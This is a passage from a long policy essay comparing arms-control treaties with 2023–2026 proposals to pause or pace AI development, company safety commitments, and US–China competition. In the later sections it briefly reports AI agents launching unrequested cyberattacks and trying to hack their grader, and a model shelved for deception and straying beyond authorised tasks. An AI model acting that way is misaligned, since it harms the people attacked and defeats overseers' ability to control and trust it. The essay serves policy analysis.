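They illustrate this with a model of a treaty to cut tariffs. Deeper cuts make cheating more profitable, so deterring it takes longer retaliation. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions. Their example from arms control is the Soviet–American SALT II agreement of 1979, which left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. They concede that the missile treaty of 1987 and the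 treaties that followed it made much deeper cuts with no provisions for enforcement, but they doubt that this means much, because the Soviet system was collapsing.

Their main opponents, Abram and Antonia Chayes, argue in *On Compliance* (1993) that nobody can measure how often states comply in general. For example, it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They prefer to assume that states usually try to comply, partly because governments negotiate treaties to suit their own interests and officials follow rules by habit. They think few apparent violations are deliberate, and that most come from vague wording, a lack of means to carry out a promise, or the time that social and economic changes take.

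Parts of the table support them. Vague wording caused much of the argument about very small nuclear tests and the Wuhan grant, and Yeltsin seems to have found it hard to shut down his own germ laboratories. But the most serious breaches were deliberate. The Soviet government resumed nuclear testing in 1961 and built a secret germ weapons programme, and He Jiankui forged his ethics papers. The Chayeses wrote that all but one of the arms control violations that the United States regularly alleged against the Soviet Union, a radar in Siberia, were open to dispute. But American officials had also alleged a germ weapons programme, and Yeltsin had admitted to it a year before the article appeared.

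How much a moratorium demanded doesn't neatly separate those that held from those that failed, either. Staying away from mirror bacteria requires almost nobody to give up anything at present. But Gorbachev's moratorium was a real sacrifice, and he kept it for nineteen months. The table has no example of a state keeping a demanding promise for decades when nobody could check.

The broadest statistical evidence comes from a 2022 review in *PNAS*. Its researchers collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. To compare outcomes as different as trade and child labour, they converted each result to a Z-statistic, which measures the size of an estimated effect relative to its uncertainty. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the results. Only treaties on trade and finance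 had measurable effects of the intended kind; those on security, human rights and the environment did not. Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that looked promising was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Provisions for oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

This finding seriously challenges the expectation that a treaty will work because it includes reporting and oversight. It is weaker evidence about arms control, because the review left out treaties between two countries, and so most Soviet–American agreements. A treaty can also have no measurable effect without any cheating, if the states that signed it would have obeyed its terms anyway, as Downs and colleagues would predict. Enforcement may also be unusually easy in trade, because a country can answer a tariff with one of its own.

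### Chemical and nuclear weapons treaties with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the inspectors that the germ weapons treaty lacks. They watch states destroy their declared stocks, and they visit chemical plants. By July 2023, when the United States finished destroying its stockpile, they had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. The states gave up weapons of some military value, though not a great deal. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the mere threat of gas is useful in battle because it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks.

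Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack had killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors confirmed that these were gone. But it kept others, and international investigators later held its air force responsible for several attacks with sarin and chlorine. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that his government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) noted that this was the first such destruction since 2014. A fuller account of Syria's weapons, like that of the Soviet germ programme, came only after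 a change of government.

Inspectors are much better at confirming what a state declares than at finding what it hides. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, but none did in the convention's first twenty-five years. NIPP (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect negotiations. That fits the private approaches to Gorbachev about Soviet germ weapons, but not the quick American return to underground nuclear testing in 1961.

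The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars members from acquiring nuclear weapons, except for the five states that already had them. Carl Robichaud, who runs grants on nuclear risk for a philanthropic organisation, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the treaty was more a signal than a barrier in its early years. Inspectors saw only the sites that a state declared, and they did not discover Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. About 140 states have since accepted stricter inspections. Libya and Syria also cheated, and North Korea secretly extracted plutonium, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

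The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues against an AI treaty on the grounds that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined that treaty, and Israel had built its bomb by 1967, before the treaty was signed. Of the four, only North Korea joined the treaty and broke it. The article is more convincing when it argues that many American allies went without the bomb because they expected the United States to defend them.

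A stronger objection to crediting the treaty, described in CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, is that states joined because they didn't want the bomb anyway. Statistical studies have not settled the matter. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts thirteen, with varied results, and explains that so few countries have sought the bomb that reclassifying one or two can change the answer.

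### How often fears about rivals were right

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might be able to make nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. A secret study behind the forecast named eight countries that might acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had done so by then. India tested in 1974, and South Africa later built six warheads and dismantled them. The other four never built any. The forecasters had assumed that a country able to build the bomb would do so. But the forecast may have been more reasonable than the outcome suggests, because their warnings helped bring about the treaties and alliances that kept the number down.

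American analysts have also underestimated rivals. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, a few months after they had forecast it for mid-1953. They were slow to recognise the size of the Soviet germ weapons programme too. But scientists and officials overestimated Germany's progress towards a bomb for most of the Second World War, and Soviet officials overestimated the American germ weapons programme.

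Several of the false alarms persisted because people treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment. General Groves wanted proof that Germany had no bomb. In 2002, according to Coe and Vaynman, American intelligence presumed that Iraq still had programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction, and attributed the lack of evidence to Iraq's past skill at hiding them. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996. It kept inspectors out of some places because Saddam Hussein feared, with reason, that they would help the CIA overthrow him.

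The "missile gap" was the largest overestimate of the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence then estimated that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by about 1962. Khrushchev fed the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. American spy satellites began returning photographs in August of that year, and by September 1961 analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

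The same satellites that later made it possible to verify missile treaties thus corrected a false alarm within about a year. No instrument could do this for germ weapons. But even good information about missiles did not stop the buildup. Kennedy's government had already accelerated its missile programmes, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union expanded its own force, partly in response, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

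## Calls to pause AI and what the companies did, 2023 to 2026

No major government has promised to stop developing AI. Researchers and campaigners have asked developers to stop, but no leading developer has agreed. Several companies have promised to stop if their own models became too dangerous to handle. The company that made the best-known of these promises withdrew it less than two and a half years later, citing its competitors.

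### The open letters of 2023 and 2025

The first prominent proposal for an AI pause was the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which a non-profit called the Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted a pause that was public and verifiable and included all the main developers, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't quickly agree to one. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, but not the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

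None of those companies promised or announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training a model called Gemini, and in December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. The same month, Musk announced xAI, an AI company he had incorporated shortly before the letter came out. OpenAI came closest to doing what the signatories asked. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, though it was still building on GPT-4. But Altman had criticised the letter, and there is no sign that the letter changed OpenAI's plans.

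Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thought in September 2026 that the 2023 proposal for a six-month pause had "made little sense". He argued that nobody could have used the extra time well, because the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently on their own or to deceive people significantly. Studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair point about technical research, but the signatories also wanted to use the six months to write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit, which did not require better models. Three and a half years after the proposal, Amodei was himself asking the industry to admit outside evaluators.

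The same institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform all humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and strong public support. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The statement set no end date and did not specify who would decide when the conditions were met, which was also a weakness of the 2015 summit statement on edited embryos. Unlike the 2023 letter, it did not ask developers to stop training their next models, so a company that ignored it would look no different from one that complied.

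### What the companies promised

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.

Anthropic had already made a more detailed promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, three days before the six-month pause requested in the open letter would have ended. The policy set out the precautions required at each level of model capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the right precautions in place before a model reached the next level. In the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*,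 Anthropic wrote that its system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

This was a promise to pause unilaterally, with an exception. Anthropic said it might loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it widened the exception, saying it might also lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without adequate ones, because Anthropic would then add little risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raised the same objection to their own case against racing, that most of the danger exists anyway if a rival continues.

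OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar changes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. The April 2025 version still required a halt at that level until the company had worked out adequate safeguards. But it also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection, provided it said so publicly and judged that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, listed pausing development or deployment as one possible response if safeguards were not ready in time. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

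By the spring of 2025, all three companies had made their restraint depend partly on their rivals. The clauses could release a company from its obligations if a competitor was reckless, but they did not create a mutual pause, because a competitor's caution added no obligations.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The company is not known to have invoked this clause, which would be difficult to enforce because OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified.

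The companies also wrote the tests, ran them and judged the results. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third level so that it no longer required protection against some of the most capable insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level. The change may have been sensible, since defending against a company's own skilled engineers is extremely hard. But a state bound by a treaty usually can't rewrite the rules a week before they apply.

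### Anthropic withdraws its promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, without the commitment to pause. The company argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). One executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). In a statement to Business Insider, the company also blamed the lack of effective regulation (reported in Firstpost, *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*).

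This is the race argument with companies in place of countries. Premise 1 was true, since Anthropic's competitors were not going to stop. Premise 3 depended on Anthropic's belief that it was more careful than its competitors. That belief may be right, but every developer has an interest in believing the same about itself.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) retains a narrower promise about competitors, set out in an appendix. Time reported that the company would delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This commitment is more defensible than the old one, because a leader can slow down without being overtaken at once. It is also easier to escape, because several American companies are usually within a few months of one another and each can plausibly say that it is not clearly in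 front.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its promise, and that some now consider laboratories' safety commitments worthless. Strictly speaking, Anthropic revoked the promise openly, and it is not known to have trained a model that the old text forbade. Eisenhower did much the same in December 1959, when he declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing. But a promise to stop at a dangerous point is useful only if it lasts until that point. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and it withdrew the promise as its models were approaching the capabilities the promise was about. The policy has also remained easy to revise. The changelog of version 3.4 lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and five between February and July 2026.

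### From pausing to pacing

The debate changed in the summer of 2026, when AI companies began to say that their models were nearly able to build their own successors. Anthropic raised the possibility of a pause for this reason in early June. Amodei explained the conditions in an interview reported in Good Morning America's *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026). All the relevant developers would have to agree, including those in hostile countries, and others would have to be able to verify that they had stopped. "My point is that we should be willing to at least try," he said. He also said that he did not trust China at all.

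On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down, a much smaller request than the 2023 appeal. The industry's leaders had mostly ignored that appeal, but this one came from their own employees.

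Amodei took up the employees' phrase in September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind since 2023. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of models. Second, he was alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was slight, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

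His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult and would need the government's support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
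3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

Verification comes first in this plan, a lesson the nuclear powers learned only after 1961. But Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to comparing Anthropic's evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks take their supervisors seriously because the government can punish banks, and Anthropic's evaluators had no such backing. Karpf also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation, which went ahead on 19 November.

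Altman and Musk both endorsed the essay. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, grants that the pacing proposal may be sincere but argues that it would also benefit the leading companies by giving them time to work through the imbalances, or "overhangs", that rapid advances in models create. Reagan's officials were similarly suspicious of the timing of Gorbachev's moratorium.

The US government's first response focused mostly on safety checks. On 29 September several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, not just the systems that signatories of the 2025 statement wanted to ban. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed under the accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors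 by the end of the year. Neither measure requires companies to stop or slow AI development.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence in the ordinary sense and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and it would pause the development of advanced AI. According to the magazine Reason, which opposes the bill, the ban would criminalize some of today's AI. The bill has not become law. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

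### The November outline

"Pacing" became popular before anyone had settled what it meant. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) uses it to mean adjusting the speed of progress to what institutions can handle. He distinguishes this from a pause, which he considers a likely blunder because development might later resume in worse conditions. He warns that until pacing is clearly defined, opponents will attack things its supporters don't want, and supporters will promise benefits it can't deliver.

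Amodei offered a partial definition on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's release, or even its training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The most specific proposal was a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable model to help build later ones. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the law could still be sued for harm caused by its carelessness.

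The waiting period is aimed at the feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. The forecaster Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated how much difference it would make. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, compares the law with two steps that Anthropic announced the same day, a 14-day waiting period of its own and a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. These are the group's median estimates:

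| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait, required by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait, if kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The group thinks that the six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it suspects that its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because research continues during the delay. These numbers are very uncertain, and the first row generously assumes that the law would take effect in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. Even so, a waiting period seems to have a larger effect than its length implies, because it slows every cycle of the loop, while delaying a single training run has much less effect.

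Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since the delay may erase a good part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives.

### What the companies held back

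Companies did hold back some models and some work in 2026, although no law made them do so:

| When | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws | About two months, until it released a similar model with safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October | Shelved, with a later model released in November |
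| November | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | Until safety and security measures keep up |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

OpenAI's decision to give up the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had already finished, is the clearest case of a company making a sacrifice to meet its own standard. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. But a company also has ordinary commercial reasons not to sell a product that deceives its customers.

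The first three entries in the table concern release, not development. A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it in its own research, so these decisions protect customers and bystanders more than they slow the race. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes Anthropic's November decision as a way to let safety and security catch up. The delay to pretraining does affect development. Anthropic said it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) puts the start of pretraining in January at the earliest.

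Outsiders can now check some of this. Anthropic said in October that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. The company can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. No one had such access during the gene-splicing pause of 1974, when scientists trusted one another to comply. But all five decisions were voluntary, and most were short. A company that reversed one would face no penalty except embarrassment.

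### "We will lose our edge to China"

In Washington, opponents of a pause quickly answered with the race argument. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). The same day, he said that people should resist any attempt by Congress to impose an "emergency moratorium" (Phifer 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*).

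Two days later Johnson made the remark, mentioned earlier, about losing the American edge. In the same conversation, Reuters reports, he said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If a slower American industry would lose to China, it would lose whether the slowdown was voluntary or required by law. Johnson might reply that companies can speed up again within days, while Congress takes years to repeal a law. That would be a reasonable argument against rigid rules, but it is a different argument from the one about losing to China.

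President Trump shared Johnson's view that slowing down would mean losing to China, according to the Danish report *Kongresleder afviser at bremse udvikling af AI* ("Congressional leader refuses to slow AI development", B.T., 2026). Trump's position softened a little that autumn. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

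David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had co-signed the administration's 2025 AI strategy, *Winning the Race*. But his main reply to Amodei's November outline was that it amounted to "regulatory capture", meaning established companies were shaping the rules to keep out competitors. This objection to the companies' motives would apply even if China did not exist, and it gives no reason to think the danger is small.

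Supporters of pacing also mostly accept premise 3. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers the China objection by arguing that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Supporters therefore disagree with Johnson mostly about how much of the lead a slowdown would use up.

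Premise 2 gets less attention, although Amodei makes an important concession about it. He wants Anthropic to be a leading company so that others will copy its safety practices, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff, because competitors copy the speed as well as the precautions, and the precautions are inadequate. If Amodei is right about the acceleration, some of the pressure that made Anthropic abandon its promise to pause came from its own progress.

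### Who wants a unilateral pause?

Most campaigners for a pause do not propose that the United States stop alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirizes the confusion in a dialogue between a supporter who keeps describing a bilateral agreement and an opponent who keeps attacking a unilateral pause. It quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for an international treaty that China would have to sign, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, who writes that the goal is not for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, who spoke at protests for a pause, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else.

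The dialogue is right about these people, and Johnson's argument counts against their proposal only if he adds that China would refuse or cheat. But the dialogue's claim that "almost nobody" wants a unilateral pause is a little too strong. Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The Sanders–Casar bill would also bind American developers before any foreign government had agreed to do the same. Gorbachev also paused first and sought agreement afterward in 1985, but the United States never joined him.

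Amodei's position has been harder to follow. In June he said that a verified pause with everyone in it was worth trying. In the November essay he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and adding that he believes AI can be built safely. He wrote in brackets that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This is a new promise of a unilateral pause, and Anthropic alone would decide whether the condition had been met. Nine months earlier, the company had withdrawn its old promise on the ground that stopping alone could make the world less safe.

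On 6 December, Amodei said in a post that the American industry should not pause unless China did too (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). He called the chance of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) describes the condition as a verifiable global freeze. Amodei thought such a pause could give researchers at least another year or two to work on safety.

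The two statements are easier to reconcile on feasibility than on desirability. A pause with a very low chance of happening is close to infeasible, and the fear of authoritarian states developing powerful AI first is a reason only against a pause that excludes them. But a mutual pause would delay the medical and economic benefits of AI as much as a unilateral one. A week earlier, Amodei had given those benefits as a reason against pausing. By December he apparently thought the extra time was worth the delay. Lifland would say it isn't nearly enough time. He expects that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so thinks international agreement is probably necessary, not just desirable.

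Amodei doubts that such an agreement would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). He considers another kind of global slowdown more realistic, in which democracies regulate their own companies and restrict China's access to advanced chips, and China limits its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. This would not depend on Beijing keeping a promise, but it assumes that Chinese leaders would fear AI enough to restrain their own companies even while the United States was trying to keep China behind.

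## Whether China would carry on if the United States paused

Mike Johnson and Dario Amodei disagree about slowing down partly because they expect different things of China. Johnson thinks Chinese developers would carry on and overtake the Americans, while Amodei hopes China's leaders would fear AI enough to restrain those developers. In 1950 Truman asked only whether the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb. The same question about China and AI is fairly easy to answer, since Chinese companies already build advanced models of their own. It is harder to tell whether they could improve as fast without American models to learn from, and whether their government would want them to if the United States had stopped.

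### How quickly Chinese companies catch up

Chinese developers have followed at least one important American advance within months. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, only four months later.

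This single case is almost two years old, and it shows how quickly a method spread, not how far apart the two countries' best models are today. Comparing release dates also leaves out models the public can't use. American companies hold back some of their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, so the gap between the best models inside the companies is probably wider than the gap between released ones. Chinese companies may be holding models back too, and outsiders can't measure either country's unreleased models.

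The case partly supports Johnson. If Chinese developers can usually follow within months, they would soon catch up with American developers who paused. But with R1 they were catching up, and they might be slower at moving ahead alone.

### The gap in computing power

The American lead in computing power is much larger. In May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the computing power recorded in a database of AI supercomputers kept by the research group Epoch AI, and China had about 15 per cent. The database covers only part of the world's machines and the figures are old, but a gap that size is unlikely to have closed.

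The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200, which is not Nvidia's most advanced (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Eight days later the Chinese news outlet Caixin (2026) reported that Washington had blacklisted several Southeast Asian companies, one of them linked to Alibaba.

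Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind". He was defending his government's policy, and the low orders may also mean that Chinese companies can manage without American chips, which would give Washington less leverage over them.

Chinese developers released rivals to OpenAI's o1 within months, even though China is far behind the United States in computing power. They managed this partly because they have learned to get more out of each chip, and some rent machines abroad. They also learn from the American companies ahead of them.

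### How much China learns from American models

OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, but the release showed competitors that reasoning models were worth building. Arbel and Tokson use the episode to argue that a leader that moves faster often speeds up its competitors too. Herbert York made a similar point about the first American hydrogen bomb test.

Developers can also copy more directly through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Arbel and Tokson add that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT. That is weaker evidence, because the internet contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and a model could learn to do this from that text without anyone copying on purpose.

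American companies also learn from Chinese ones. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. Arbel and Tokson think o1 even helped China by shifting the competition from chips, where the Americans had the advantage, to algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could make their own discoveries.

Premise 2 of the race argument is that our pausing will not change what the rival does. If American models speed up Chinese ones, this is partly false even if nobody in Beijing changes their mind. An American pause would leave Chinese developers with no newer American models to copy and nobody to show them which expensive ideas work. Nobody seems to have measured how much this would slow them. The slowdown would also be delayed, because they could keep distilling existing American models until they caught up. The United States would therefore probably lose most of its lead before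 Chinese developers slowed much. American companies could also slow them somewhat without pausing, by keeping their best models private or getting better at catching fraudulent accounts.

Some technologies leak much more slowly. Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have kept leads of decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because these depend on factories, huge investments and skills that nobody has written down. This helps explain why China is much further behind in chips than in models. It also means that the shortage of chips would probably hold Chinese developers back more in a long pause than it does now, because they would have to do more of their own experiments.

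### What Chinese leaders and companies want

In 2017, before the current American talk of an AI race, the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. An American pause would not remove the reasons for that plan, which include economic growth and military strength.

But wanting to lead in AI is different from wanting to build superintelligence. China's cabinet, the State Council, issued an "AI Plus" plan in August 2025 that is mainly about getting AI into industry, public services and daily life. A government with those priorities could get much of what it wants from existing models, and might see less need to rush to build more advanced ones if nobody else were doing so.

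Some Chinese companies say they want superintelligence. In the autumn of 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described a path to it in which AI would first learn from people, then act on their behalf, and finally improve itself and surpass them. The American Enterprise Institute cited this plan as an argument against a unilateral pause. The plan is good evidence of what Alibaba's leaders hope for, but the $53 billion attached to it was a three-year budget for cloud computing and AI infrastructure in general. Much of that spending would make commercial sense for a company with no interest in superintelligence. Alibaba also depends on its government's tolerance far more than American companies do.

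Chinese regulators already control the release of models more tightly than American regulators do. Since August 2023, developers of many AI services have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the services to the public. The rules exempt research that stays inside a company, so they would not stop anyone from training a much more powerful model. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), from a national standards committee, lists the risk that AI might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. At a meeting in Beijing the same year, prominent Chinese scientists joined Western scientists in stating that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

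At the White House in September 2026, President Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and called for it to stay "always under human control", according to the Chinese account reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). Xi made the same appeal at a gathering in Shenzhen in November. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

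In public, the Chinese leader asks for restraint more readily than the American one. This is weak evidence that China would stop, because the country that is behind loses the least when everyone slows down. "Under human control" also doesn't forbid anything in particular, since a company could train a superintelligence and claim it was under control. None of these statements, rules or frameworks has required a Chinese developer to give up building a more capable model.

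### Why a slowdown can look like containment

An American proposal to slow AI down can look to Beijing like a plan to keep China behind. In Amodei's scheme, the democracies first agree among themselves, and in the version he considers most realistic, they also keep restricting China's access to chips. China would be asked to accept limits while the United States kept its lead. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The Commerce Department had tightened the chip rules three days before the two presidents met.

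The Chinese foreign ministry objects to arrangements that leave China out. On 16 November a reporter asked its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. According to China News Service (2026), she replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity, and that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles.

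The suspicion that an American pause would be a trick is convenient for anyone in China who wants no limits at all. But even if it is unfair, it could give the Chinese government a reason to carry on. Sakharov thought that Stalin's government would have seen an American renunciation of the hydrogen bomb as a trick. Beijing could more easily see a pause that way if the United States kept every chip restriction in place than if it offered something in return.

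### The summits in Washington and Shenzhen

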